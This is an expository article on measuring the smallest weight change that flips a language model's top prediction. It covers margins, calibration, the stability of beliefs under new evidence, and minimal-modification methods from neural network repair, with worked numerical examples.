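# Measuring how far a language model's weights must change before its prediction changes

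## Predictions, probabilities and margins in a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The probabilities depend on the model's weights (also called parameters), a long list of numbers that are set during training and ordinarily stay fixed while people use the model. A small change to the weights shifts the probabilities a little, and a large enough change makes a different token the most probable. How large the change must be varies from prompt to prompt, and can be measured as the size of the smallest weight change that makes a chosen answer the most probable. This size is a different quantity from the answer's probability.

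### From the hidden state to the top output

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is" and only three single-token continuations matter: Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne. The model passes the prompt through a stack of layers, each of which produces a vector of numbers called an activation or hidden state. The last layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt feeds the output layer. In this example, that hidden state has just two numbers, (2, 1).

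The output layer has one row of weights for each token. The model computes a token's logit, or raw score, by multiplying each number in the hidden state by the matching number in that token's row and adding the products.

| Answer | Row of output weights | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | (1, 1) | 3.0 | 0.69 |
| Sydney | (0.5, 1) | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Melbourne | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.06 |

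Real models do the same thing with far more numbers. Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* uses a small model with 124,439,808 weights. Its hidden state has 768 numbers and its output layer has 50,257 rows, so the output layer alone has about 38.6 million weights.

The last column of the table comes from the softmax function, which turns logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, write it as

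$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

where $x_k$ is the logit of token $k$ and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the user chooses. The table uses $T = 1$. Canberra has the highest logit, so it is the top output, and a model that always picks the likeliest option prints it. Many systems instead draw a token at random according to the probabilities. Such a system prints Sydney about one time in four with no change to anything inside the model, so a different printed answer is not by itself evidence of a different prediction.

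The margin between two answers is the logit of one minus the logit of the other. Canberra's margin over Sydney is 1. Dividing one softmax probability by another cancels the sum underneath, which leaves (at $T = 1$)

$$\frac{p_a}{p_b} = e^{x_a - x_b}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ln\frac{p_a}{p_b} = x_a - x_b .$$

The margin is therefore the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, and it is zero when they are tied. Anyone who has both probabilities can calculate it without the logits. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate next-word prediction with the prompt "So long and thanks for", giving "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The margin between these two words is ln(0.44/0.33), or about 0.29.

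A margin depends on the logits of only two answers, whereas a probability depends on the logits of all of them. If Melbourne's logit rose to 2.0, Canberra's probability would fall from 0.69 to 0.58, but its margin over Sydney would stay at 1. Temperature also changes the probabilities without changing the logits, so the margins and the order of the answers stay the same. Canberra's probability is 0.53 at $T = 2$ and 0.88 at $T = 0.5$. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) describes a similar effect inside the network, where "entropy neurons" raise or lower the probability of the predicted token without changing the tokens' ranking.

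A gradient is the list of rates at which a quantity changes as each weight changes. For example, the first number in the hidden state is 2, so raising the first number in Canberra's row by 0.1 raises Canberra's logit by 0.2, and the rate for that weight is 2. The gradient of the Canberra–Sydney margin contains one such rate for every weight in the model, including weights in earlier layers, which affect the margin by changing the hidden state. Training uses the gradient of the loss, which is high when the model gives the true next token a low probability. The training algorithm moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

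A norm is a rule for measuring the size of a change. For example, lowering the two numbers in Canberra's row by 0.4 and 0.3 reduces Canberra's logit to 1.9 and puts Sydney first. The L2 norm of this change, the square root of the summed squares, is 0.5. Its L∞ norm, the largest change to any one number, is 0.4. Some smaller changes would also put Sydney first.

### What counts as a prediction

The simplest prediction is a single next token, and a multiple-choice question can reduce a longer answer to that form. Jurafsky and Martin show a template for sorting reviews that lists the options (P) for positive and (N) for negative and ends with an opening parenthesis, so that the next token is very likely to be one of the two letters. The margin between P and N then summarises the choice, but only for that exact wording. Keeling and Street point out that models give different probabilities for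 "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", so a margin computed on one prompt may not hold for a paraphrase.

A language model produces longer answers one token at a time. When asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, it may first give "Charles" the highest probability. Once "Charles" is part of the text, the model computes new probabilities, and "Darwin" may then have the highest. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step, so it shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer (fifty tokens at 0.8 each give about 0.000014). Choosing the most likely token at every step need not produce the most likely answer. If the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and A has two equally likely endings while B has only one, then each answer starting with A has probability 0.3 and the answer starting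 with B has probability 0.4. Choosing the most likely token at each step would still produce an answer starting with A, because A is the more likely first token.

"Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, account for this by drawing many answers from a model, having a second model reduce each one to a short canonical form, and counting the share that falls in each group. That share is a probability for a meaning, computed from many answers rather than from a single logit. Anyone measuring how far the weights must move before the answer changes has to decide first whether a change of phrasing counts.

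When a language model writes "I am 80% sure", it produces "80" for the same reason it produced "Canberra", because that token scored well after the preceding text. The "80" has its own competing tokens and margins, so a weight change could turn it into 60 without changing the answer, or the reverse. *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, found a similar separation when models were pressured through conversation. Three identical assertions could push a model off a correct answer, yet no model's average reported confidence moved by more than 0.079 in any arm of the experiment. Two of the models often gave no usable confidence figure, so their averages cover only the cases where they did.

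### Probability, calibration and resistance to change

How probable is this answer? Softmax settles that for one prompt, given the weights and the temperature.

A model is calibrated if, among the questions where it gives its answer a probability of 70%, about 70% of the answers are right, and likewise for other probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation for why plain next-token training tends to produce calibration. If a model were right only 60% of the time when it gave 70%, lowering the probability of those answers slightly would reduce the loss, and training should already have made such an easy improvement. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion weights and found that base models, which have only next-token training, were well calibrated when they answered briefly. Models lost this calibration after reinforcement learning for instruction-following, or when they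 wrote out their reasoning first. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews earlier work with the same pattern, including a finding that the confidence instruction-tuned models state in words is better calibrated than their output probabilities.

A language model's stated probabilities can be poorly calibrated. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve. On the 87 that survived an audit, its mean stated probability of success was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine (10.3%). The probabilities were still somewhat useful for ranking, since a problem it solved had a higher stated probability than one it failed about 71% of the time. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which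 scored the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 questions, found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and cautions that reported probabilities may partly reflect how the prompt frames the request.

A model's prediction and its probability do not determine how much must change before the prediction changes, as an example with a coin shows. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers an ideal observer who starts with no view about the coin's bias. This observer gives heads a probability of 0.5 after either one head in two tosses or twenty heads in forty. If the next toss lands heads, the probability rises to 0.6 in the short series and to about 0.51 in the long one. Actual language models fit this ideal poorly. In nine models with 8 to 397 billion weights, Li and colleagues measured how many new tosses an existing estimate was worth. An estimate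 based on 64 past tosses should be worth 64 new ones, but the measured value ranged from 20 to 53 when the prompt listed the tosses and from 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, make a similar distinction for factual claims. They train a classifier to estimate, from a model's hidden states, the probability the model gives a claim. They then place before the claim other statements that the model does not reject, and count how often the claim's estimated probability stays above a threshold. Across 12 models, the claim's own probability accounted for a median of less than half the variation in this score in each of three subject areas. Among claims with matched probability, the less stable ones moved more under repeated challenge in 83.3% of model and subject-area pairings.

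Both studies change the text and hold the weights fixed, so they support the general distinction but do not show how an answer responds to a change in weights. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) draws a similar distinction for small disturbances of the last hidden state.

Philosophers disagree about whether any of these numbers is a degree of belief. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose that a model's credence, or degree of belief, in a claim is the probability it gives to assenting when asked whether the claim is true, divided by the combined probability of assenting and dissenting. If "yes" and its equivalents get 0.6 and "no" and its equivalents get 0.2, the credence is 0.75. They add that only some models have beliefs, chiefly those whose later training rewards truthfulness. Keeling and Street reject nearly the same formula because it ignores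 replies such as "probably" and "perhaps", which also express an attitude to the claim, and because it gives different results for equivalent questions. They think it plausible that models have credences, but find the evidence inconclusive. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infer a single hidden quantity from a model's outputs and test whether it predicts responses to new prompts. They conclude that highly capable models are usefully described as having beliefs.

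Hofweber and colleagues write that the higher the credence, the harder the belief is to give up when new evidence arrives. The coin example shows that this does not always hold, because two equal probabilities there change by very different amounts after the same toss. The philosophical question can stay open in what follows, because anyone with the model's files can read its logits and weights.

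### Changing the weights

The promotion distance of an answer is the size of the smallest weight change that makes that answer the top output. The flip distance is the size of the smallest weight change that displaces the current top output, so it equals the smallest promotion distance among the rivals. In the Australian example, Sydney and Melbourne each have a promotion distance, and the smaller of the two is Canberra's flip distance. Both distances depend on the norm and on which weights are allowed to change.

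Several common practices change a model's weights. Engineers round weights to lower precision to save memory and computing time. This changes a great many weights at once, each by at most half a rounding step if it is rounded to the nearest available value. Developers train a finished model further on new material, and researchers edit selected weights to replace one stored fact with another. Hofweber and colleagues class further training and editing as external modifications, meaning changes made to a model rather than its own response to evidence. Jurafsky and Martin note that a prompt changes the context and the activations but not the weights.

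People who round, retrain or edit a model are seldom looking for the smallest change that would flip a particular answer, so the flip distance gives them a lower bound on the size of change that could flip it. A smaller change, measured in the same norm and confined to the same weights, leaves the top output in place, while a larger one may or may not change it, depending on its direction.

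## Why equal probabilities can hide different robustness

An answer's flip distance depends on its margins over the other possible answers and on how quickly those margins change as the weights change. The answer's probability does not in general determine either of these. Two predictions can therefore have equal probability even though one needs a much larger weight change before it flips.

### Equal top probability, different margins

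Suppose a model gives its top output a probability of 0.40 on each of two prompts. On the first prompt the runner-up has 0.39 and many other tokens share the remaining 0.21. On the second, six rivals have 0.10 each. The margins over the closest rival are

$$\ln\frac{0.40}{0.39} \approx 0.025 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ln\frac{0.40}{0.10} \approx 1.39 .$$

The second margin is about 55 times the first. If weight changes moved both margins at the same rate, changing the second prediction would take a weight change about 55 times as large.

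In a model with 50,257 tokens, an answer with probability 0.40 can have any margin from just above zero to about 10.4. The margin is largest when all the other tokens share the remaining 0.60 equally. A more probable answer can also have a smaller margin than a less probable one. For example, an answer at 0.55 with a single rival at 0.45 has a margin of 0.20, while an answer at 0.40 with six rivals at 0.10 each has a margin of 1.39.

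A top probability $p$ above one half guarantees a minimum margin. The runner-up can have at most $1-p$, so the margin is at least $\ln(p/(1-p))$, or 2.20 for an answer at 0.90. When there are only two possible answers, the runner-up has exactly $1-p$, so $p$ determines the margin.

### Equal probabilities, different sensitivity

Even when the margins are equal too, the flip distances can differ. Take a model with two answers, yes and no, and only two weights, $w = (1, -0.5)$. It encodes each prompt as a pair of numbers $x$, and the margin of yes over no is

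$$m = w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 .$$

| Prompt | Contributions to the margin | Margin | Probability of yes | Length of input | Flip distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 4) | 3 and −2 | 1 | 0.73 | 5 | 0.2 |

Both prompts give the same probabilities for both answers, so nothing in the model's output separates them. The flip distances in the last column come from a short derivation. Let $\delta$ be the change to the weights. The new margin is $m + \delta \cdot x$, and it reaches zero when $\delta \cdot x = -m$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much a change of a given length can do:

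$$|\delta \cdot x| \le \|\delta\|\,\|x\| ,$$

where the double bars stand for the L2 norm. No change shorter than $m/\|x\|$ can bring the margin to zero. The change $\delta = -\frac{m}{\|x\|^2}\,x$, which points directly against the input vector, has exactly this length and does bring it to zero. Therefore

$$\text{flip distance} = \frac{m}{\|x\|} ,$$

the margin divided by the length of the input vector. At exactly this distance the two answers tie, and any further step in the same direction puts the other answer on top.

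For the prompt (3, 4), the smallest change is (−0.12, −0.16). It makes the weights (0.88, −0.66) and the two contributions 2.64 and −2.64, which cancel. The same change hardly affects the prompt (1, 0), whose margin falls to 0.88 and whose probability falls from 0.73 to 0.71.

A prediction in this model is fragile when its margin is small relative to the length of the input. The margin of (3, 4) is a small difference between two large opposing contributions. Cutting the first weight by 10% reduces the margin of (1, 0) by 0.1 but reduces that of (3, 4) by 0.3. A long input does not make a prediction fragile by itself, because the prompt (5, 0) also has length 5 but has a margin of 5 and a flip distance of 1. Fragility also doesn't require cancellation. With weights (1, 0) and the prompt (1, 5), the second weight contributes nothing to the margin, but the flip distance is only about 0.2 because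 any change to that weight is multiplied by 5.

The weight vector (1, −0.5) has length 1.12, so a flip distance of 1 is 89% of that length and a flip distance of 0.2 is 18%. In a deep network, the length of the margin's gradient replaces the length of the input, but only as an approximation.

The same thing can happen with two answers, neither of which is the model's top prediction. In this example, the weights are still (1, −0.5), but the model encodes each possible answer to a single prompt as its own pair of numbers and computes a logit from each pair.

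| Answer | Encoding | Logit | Probability | Promotion distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.58 | already on top |
| B | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.21 | 1 |
| C | (3, 4) | 1 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

The margin of A over a rival is the weight vector multiplied by the difference between the two encodings, so the length in the formula is now the length of that difference. It is 1 for A and B, and √17, or about 4.12, for A and C. The smallest weight change that brings either rival level with A leaves the third answer behind both, so the third answer doesn't affect either distance. Although B and C have the same probability, bringing C level with A takes only about a quarter of the weight change that B needs. The flip distance of A is the smaller of the two distances, which is 0.24.

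B and C differ here because each answer has its own input vector. In a language model's output layer, however, every token's row multiplies the same hidden state, so if all the rows can change freely, two competing tokens with equal logits have equal promotion distances. Their distances can differ only because of earlier layers or a restriction on which weights may change.

### Weight of evidence and resilience

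In *The Weight of Arguments* (1921), John Maynard Keynes drew a similar distinction between the probability of a conclusion and the weight of the argument for it. The probability depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, while the weight depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. New relevant evidence therefore adds weight even if it lowers the probability or leaves it unchanged. Keynes was unsure how important the idea was, and thought that weights could be compared only in a limited set of cases.

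After seeing $k$ heads in $n$ tosses of a coin of unknown bias, the ideal observer described earlier gives heads on the next toss a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$. Suppose one coin has been tossed once and landed heads, and another has been tossed 1,000 times and landed heads 667 times. The observer gives heads a probability of exactly two thirds for both coins, since $668/1002 = 2/3$.

If each coin now lands tails, the probability of heads falls to 0.50 for the first coin and to 0.666 for the second. Tails becomes the likelier outcome after two tails in a row for the first coin and 335 for the second. These counts resemble a flip distance measured in tosses.

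Skyrms (1977), in *Resiliency, propensities, and causal necessity*, called this kind of resistance resiliency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes its role in a dispute about whether a single number can represent a degree of belief. Some philosophers use a set of probabilities instead, so that a well-tested fair coin gets only 0.5 and an untested coin gets the whole range from 0 to 1. Defenders of single probabilities reply that the difference already appears in how much each probability would change after another toss. The entry accepts that this distinguishes the coins but objects that it does not explain why someone might reasonably prefer to bet on the tested one.

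The width of the range is also an unreliable measure of weight. Two equally trustworthy witnesses who disagree about a coin's bias would produce a wide range even though there is evidence on both sides. There is also disagreement about whether new evidence always adds weight. *Imprecise Probability and the Weight of Arguments* reports Jochen Runde's argument that new evidence can show that the existing evidence was more limited than it seemed. For example, we might learn that most of the 1,000 tosses were of a different coin.

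### Equal predictions under new evidence

Li and colleagues call the number of new tosses that a model's estimate is worth its weight (an unfortunate word here, since it has nothing to do with the numbers inside the network). To measure it, they show the model evidence with a proportion $\pi$ of heads, add $m$ new tosses with a proportion $\kappa$ of heads, and fit the model's new prediction as

$$p_{\text{new}} = c + a\,\pi + S\,\kappa .$$

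The slope $a$ is the remaining influence of the old evidence, and $S$ is the influence of the new tosses. The belief is worth $m \times a/S$ tosses. For the ideal observer with 64 old tosses and $m = 16$ new ones, $a$ is 64/82 and $S$ is 16/82, so the belief is worth 64 tosses, which matches the number of old tosses.

Their most direct test does not need the fitted slopes. The researchers gave 64 tosses to each of the six models they ran themselves, which have 8 to 32 billion weights. The tosses came in two versions, one written out toss by toss and the other summarised as a count of heads and tails. Both versions are the same evidence to the ideal observer. The researchers picked out cases where the model's estimates after the two versions agreed to within 0.02, then added the same 16 tosses to both.

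In five of the six models, equal estimates were not equally resistant to change. In four of these, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the written-out record. In the fifth, Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after the record as after the summary. In Qwen3-32B, the estimate moved equally in both cases, but not when the question was worded differently.

The wording of the question could greatly change how much Llama-3.1-8B relied on a source's statement of the coin's heads rate. When asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, the model kept to the stated rate whatever the new tosses showed. When asked for the probability of heads on the next toss, it gave the statement as much weight as 54 observed tosses. The ideal observer would use the same rate to answer both questions.

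Li and colleagues propose that these models re-estimate from the text each time they answer, rather than keeping a running count of the evidence. Two further results fit this proposal. First, when three of the models reasoned in writing before answering, and so put the counts into the text, 64 tosses were worth 58 to 67 in either form. Second, the researchers steered the model by adding a chosen vector to its activations, which shifted the prediction by as much as changing the record from 25% to 75% heads.

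Sixteen new tosses then removed most of that steered shift in the two 8-billion-weight models, leaving at most 12% of it in one and 24% in the other. The corresponding figures for shifts produced by real records were 42% and 43%. A neutral passage of the same length left the steered shift in place, so it was the tosses that undid it. Qwen3.8-27B showed the opposite pattern, keeping 40% of a steered shift and 29% of one produced by a real record. The steering result therefore does not hold for every model, and all of these experiments used a single simple task.

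Dies and colleagues suggest that a model may support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which would make the Oslo claim less robust. Their stability score is the share of other statements that leave a claim's estimated probability above a threshold. The threshold is the lowest probability among the claims the model believes. The typical model's average score was 0.88 for city locations, 0.71 for medicine uses and 0.74 for word definitions.

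The score is partly consistent from model to model. After Dies and colleagues removed the part that the claim's probability could predict, the remainder was positively correlated in 99.0% of comparisons between two models. The correlations were modest, with medians between 0.23 and 0.31 in the three subject areas. The researchers acknowledge that these correlations may partly reflect the wording of the claims or the shared measuring method.

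In the test of claims with matched probability, the model first judged each claim true or false and then faced three objections from a disagreeing user. The researchers recorded the average change in the probability of the model's first answer, counting increases as well as decreases, so the measure does not show how often an answer flipped. The average change was usually larger for the less stable claims, but typically by only 0.01 to 0.03. Across the 36 combinations of model and subject area, the 95% confidence interval for this difference lay entirely above zero in 11 and entirely below it in one. The direction is fairly consistent, but the evidence for any particular model is weak.

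### Resistance to evidence and resistance to weight changes

The two-weight model shows that a prediction can resist new evidence but not weight changes, or the reverse. Its margin is $w \cdot x$, so swapping $w$ and $x$ in the earlier derivation gives $m/\|w\|$ as the smallest input change that flips the answer.

| Weights | Input | Smallest weight change that flips the answer | Smallest input change that flips the answer |
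|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.5) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.89 |
| (1, −0.5) | (3, 4) | 0.2 | 0.89 |
| (1, −10) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.10 |

Every row has a margin of 1 and a probability of 0.73. The first two predictions are equally hard to flip by changing the input, but one is five times as easy to flip by changing the weights. The first and third are equally hard to flip by changing the weights, but one is about nine times as easy to flip by changing the input. The Token Constraint Bound, a measure for language models, belongs with the last column because it concerns changes to the hidden state with the weights held fixed.

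Real evidence is more restricted than the changes considered in the last column. Another coin toss adds particular words to the prompt, and those words may not push the model's activations in the most damaging direction. A model might have a very small flip distance even if it ignores the new tosses entirely, as Llama-3.1-8B did under one of the two questions.

In large models, resistance to new evidence and resistance to weight changes may still go together to some extent, because a larger margin helps against both. The experiments on coins and factual claims cannot settle this because they kept the weights fixed. Li and colleagues suggest training two copies of a model to make the same prediction, one on examples that resemble evidence and the other directly on the target probability, and then comparing how quickly each revises it when given contrary evidence. That would show whether the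 way a model learned a prediction affects the prediction's resistance to evidence. Measuring the flip distance would still require changing the weights again.

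## Posing the smallest-weight-change problem

Let $\theta$ stand for a model's weights, $\Delta$ for a change to them, and $z_j(\theta)$ for the logit that the model gives answer $j$ on a particular prompt. The promotion distance of a target answer $t$ is the size of the solution to this problem:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \|\Delta\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad z_t(\theta+\Delta)-z_j(\theta+\Delta)\ \ge\ \gamma \quad\text{for every rival } j .$$

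The problem is to find the smallest weight change that puts the target ahead of each rival by at least the required margin $\gamma$.

Researchers who repair neural networks have studied the same problem. Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, start from a given network and look for the closest one that meets some condition on how it labels chosen inputs. Refaeli and Katz (2021), in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, call this the Minimal Modification Problem and state it almost exactly as above. Researchers repairing a network want the corrected weights and keep the change small in the hope of leaving other behaviour alone, whereas measuring robustness requires only the size of the change.

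Goldberger and colleagues also show how to solve the problem with a tool that returns only yes or no. The user checks whether any change below some limit is enough, then lowers the limit after a yes or raises it after a no. This repeats until the highest limit that gave a no is close to the lowest limit that gave a yes.

The size of the smallest weight change depends on the target prediction, the required margin, which weights may change, the norm used to measure the change, and any other outputs that must stay the same.

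### The target and the required margin

The promotion distance is the smallest weight change that makes a model give a chosen answer, and the flip distance is the smallest that makes it give any different answer. Goldberger and colleagues computed flip distances for 100 watermarks, which are inputs that a vendor trains a network to label in an unexpected way so that the vendor can recognise copies later. The network classified images of handwritten digits, and only its output layer could change. In all 100 cases, the smallest change that altered the label produced the one the network had originally ranked second. This is expected when only the output layer changes, but it need not hold when earlier layers can change.

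The constraint has to cover every rival, not only the current leader. In the Australian example, the smallest L2 change to the output layer that makes Melbourne's logit equal to Canberra's leaves both at 1.75. Sydney's logit is still 2.0, so Sydney becomes the top prediction.

The problem requires a margin because, if the new prediction only had to score higher than every rival, there would be no smallest successful change. For example, with the prompt (3, 4) in the two-weight model, "yes" and "no" tie after a change of length 0.2. Changes of 0.21, 0.201 and 0.2001 in the same direction all put "no" ahead, but a change of 0.2 does not, so for any successful change, a smaller one also succeeds.

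Setting $\gamma = 0$ restores a smallest solution, but it leaves the labels tied. In an example from Goldberger and colleagues, a small network gives two labels the scores −2 and 2, and they ask for the smallest change that makes the first score at least as high as the second. The solution makes both scores exactly 0, and they note that the network resolves ties arbitrarily. Refaeli and Katz avoid ties by requiring a small positive gap, 0.1 in their example. In *Min-Distance Attacks*, a lecture on the same problem for changes to a model's input, Chan (2020) recommends finding the point where the labels tie and then taking a small extra step.

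At temperature 1, a larger $\gamma$ makes the target at least $e^\gamma$ times as probable as any rival. For example, $\gamma = \ln 2$, or about 0.69, makes it at least twice as probable.

This does not guarantee the target any particular probability. In a model with 50,257 tokens, a target twice as probable as every rival could in principle have a probability of only 0.00004, if all the rivals shared the rest equally. Requiring a fixed probability $q$ is a different constraint:

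$$z_t - \ln \sum_{j \ne t} e^{z_j} \ \ge\ \ln\frac{q}{1-q} .$$

A fixed-probability requirement compares the target with all its rivals combined, so thousands of improbable tokens can affect it. An answer at 0.40 with six rivals at 0.10 each already leads every rival by ln 4 in log-probability, so it needs no weight change when the required margin is $\gamma = \ln 2$, but it would need one to reach a probability of 0.5. An answer at 0.55 with a single rival at 0.45 meets the 0.5 requirement but falls short of the margin. A fixed probability suits a system that samples its tokens at random, because it sets how often the target appears, while only the margin matters for a system that always prints the most likely token.

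The size of $\gamma$ also affects comparisons between prompts. In a linear model with two answers, a target that trails by $m$ has a promotion distance of $(m+\gamma)/\|x\|$. For the two earlier prompts with margins of 0.025 and 1.39, the 55-fold difference in flip distance holds only when $\gamma$ is close to zero, and it shrinks to 2.9-fold when $\gamma = \ln 2$. A study of how easily the top output changes should therefore keep $\gamma$ small, and any study should report it.

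### A hard constraint or a penalty

The problem above treats the margin as a hard constraint, so a weight change that falls slightly short of it isn't a solution. The alternative allows a shortfall but adds a penalty for it. *Online Passive-Aggressive Algorithms* (Crammer, Dekel and colleagues, 2006) develops both versions for a linear model that learns from one example at a time.

Their model predicts a label $y$, either +1 or −1, from the sign of $w \cdot x$. After each example it moves to the nearest weights that give the correct label a margin of at least 1. The shortfall before the update is $\ell = \max(0,\ 1 - y\,w\cdot x)$, and the solution is

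$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \tau\, y\, x, \qquad \tau = \frac{\ell}{\|x\|^2} .$$

The algorithm is passive when the margin is already 1 or more, leaving the weights unchanged. Otherwise it is aggressive, moving them just far enough to satisfy the constraint. The move has length $\ell/\|x\|$, so each update computes the promotion distance of the correct label at $\gamma = 1$. Crammer and colleagues call the choice of 1 "rather arbitrary".

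A single mislabelled example can force this algorithm into a large and harmful update. Crammer and colleagues therefore add two gentler versions, in which a number $C$ sets the price of missing the margin. PA-I charges in proportion to the shortfall that remains, and PA-II in proportion to its square. Both keep the same form of update:

$$\tau = \min\!\left(C,\ \frac{\ell}{\|x\|^2}\right) \ \text{(PA-I)}, \qquad \tau = \frac{\ell}{\|x\|^2 + \frac{1}{2C}} \ \text{(PA-II)} .$$

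The table shows all three rules applied to the two-weight model with weights (1, −0.5). Both prompts start with a margin of 1 in favour of yes, the target is no, and $C = 0.02$.

| Rule | Size of change, prompt (3, 4) | New margin of yes | Size of change, prompt (1, 0) | New margin of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | 0.40 | −1 | 2.00 | −1 |
| PA-I | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| PA-II | 0.20 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

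Under the hard constraint, the fragile prompt (3, 4) needs a fifth of the change that (1, 0) needs. Under both penalties the order reverses, because a penalised update is larger where weight changes have more effect and stops short of the required margin where they have little. The size of a penalised solution is therefore a distance only if the solution reaches that margin. PA-I gives the same answer as the hard constraint when $C$ is at least 0.08 for (3, 4) and at least 2 for (1, 0), but PA-II always falls slightly short of the margin.

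Larger networks show a similar shortfall. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) compares two ways of repairing an image classifier that got about 18% of a set of difficult photographs right. One method uses hard constraints, and the other trains a single layer under a penalty on the size of the change. The penalised method raised accuracy on these photographs to at most 28%, while the hard constraints gave 100% whenever a solution existed and the solver found it in time. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because Sotoudeh and Thakur also stopped the penalised training as soon as accuracy on held-out photographs began to fall.

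A penalty is still useful in a search because it gives a usable result even when no change can meet the constraint. The searcher can also increase the penalty until the target becomes the model's top prediction.

When there are more than two labels, Crammer and colleagues simplify further by imposing only the constraint that the current weights violate most. This gives a closed-form solution but ignores the other rival labels. That works for a learning algorithm, which will process more examples, but it can underestimate a promotion distance, as the case of Melbourne and Sydney shows.

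### Which weights may change

Letting more weights change can lower the distance but never raise it, since every change that was possible before is still possible. Refaeli and Katz illustrate this with a toy network that has one input, three hidden layers of two units each, and two outputs. For an input of 1, the last hidden layer's values are (10, 1) and the outputs are 11 and −11. They look for the change with the smallest L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes to the weights) that puts the second output ahead by 0.1.

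If only one layer may change, the best option is to lower a single output weight from 1 to −1.21, a change of size 2.21. That weight multiplies the 10, so the first output falls by 22.1, to −11.1.

The total change can be smaller if weights in two layers are changed. Refaeli and Katz set a weight of 0.01 in an early layer to zero, which removes the 10 from the last hidden layer and leaves the outputs at 1 and −1. Raising one output weight from −1 to 1.1 then makes the second output 1.1. The total change is 0.01 + 2.10 = 2.11.

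They caution that 2.11 may not be the smallest two-layer change, and there is a smaller one. Setting a different weight of 0.01 to zero removes the 1 from the last hidden layer instead of the 10. The outputs are then 10 and −10, and lowering one output weight from 1 to −1.01 brings the first output down to −10.1. This change has size 0.01 + 2.01 = 2.02. The size of any change a search finds is an upper bound on the distance, and the bound can be loose even in a network this small.

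Their search method, 3M-DNN, splits the network in two at some layer and picks new values for that layer. It then finds the smallest change to each part that produces those values, and repeats the process until time runs out. On a digit classifier with six hidden layers, they ran 2,000 single-input repairs changing only the output layer, then ran them again changing two layers. Using two layers reduced the average L∞ change by less than 1%, from 0.0307 to 0.0305. In a trial with three layers on one input, the smallest change the method found was 0.25, larger than any of the 2,000 output-layer changes. Letting more layers change cannot make the true minimum larger, so this result reflects how much harder the search becomes.

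Even for a single layer, the smallest change is hard to find exactly unless that layer is the last. The layer's weights determine both the values that units pass on and which units are active, so the output does not change at a steady rate as a weight changes. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore give the network two copies of its weights. They keep fixed the copy that determines which units are active, and change one layer of the copy that computes the values. The outputs are then a linear function of the change, and a linear program (a standard method for minimising under linear constraints) either finds the smallest L1 or L∞ change or proves that none exists. In a classifier with 727,626 weights, it took about eight and a half minutes to repair the predictions on all 752 difficult photographs by changing the layer whose repair did least harm elsewhere.

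However, the result is a smallest change for the two-copy network only. In the original network, the same weight change would also switch some units on or off. The linear program uses the rates at which the original network's outputs change at its current weights, so its answer can estimate the original's distance but not bound it, except for the output layer, which has no units to switch.

### The choice of norm

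When the margin is a linear function of the weights, the flip distance in each norm has a simple formula. Let $m$ be the margin and $g$ its gradient. Then

$$\text{L1: } \frac{m}{\max_i |g_i|}, \qquad \text{L2: } \frac{m}{\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}}, \qquad \text{L∞: } \frac{m}{\sum_i |g_i|} .$$

Chan derives the L2 and L∞ formulas for changes to the input, and the same argument works for weights. The L1 solution puts the whole change on the weight with the largest rate, the L2 solution changes each weight in proportion to its rate, and the L∞ solution changes every weight that has any effect by the same amount.

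The choice can also reverse a comparison. With weights (0.3, 0.2), the prompts (5, 0) and (3, 3) both have a margin of 1.5.

| Prompt | L1 flip distance | L2 flip distance | L∞ flip distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| (3, 3) | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The prompt (3, 3) is more robust than the other prompt in L1 and L2 but less robust in L∞, so the norm should match the kind of change someone is worried about.

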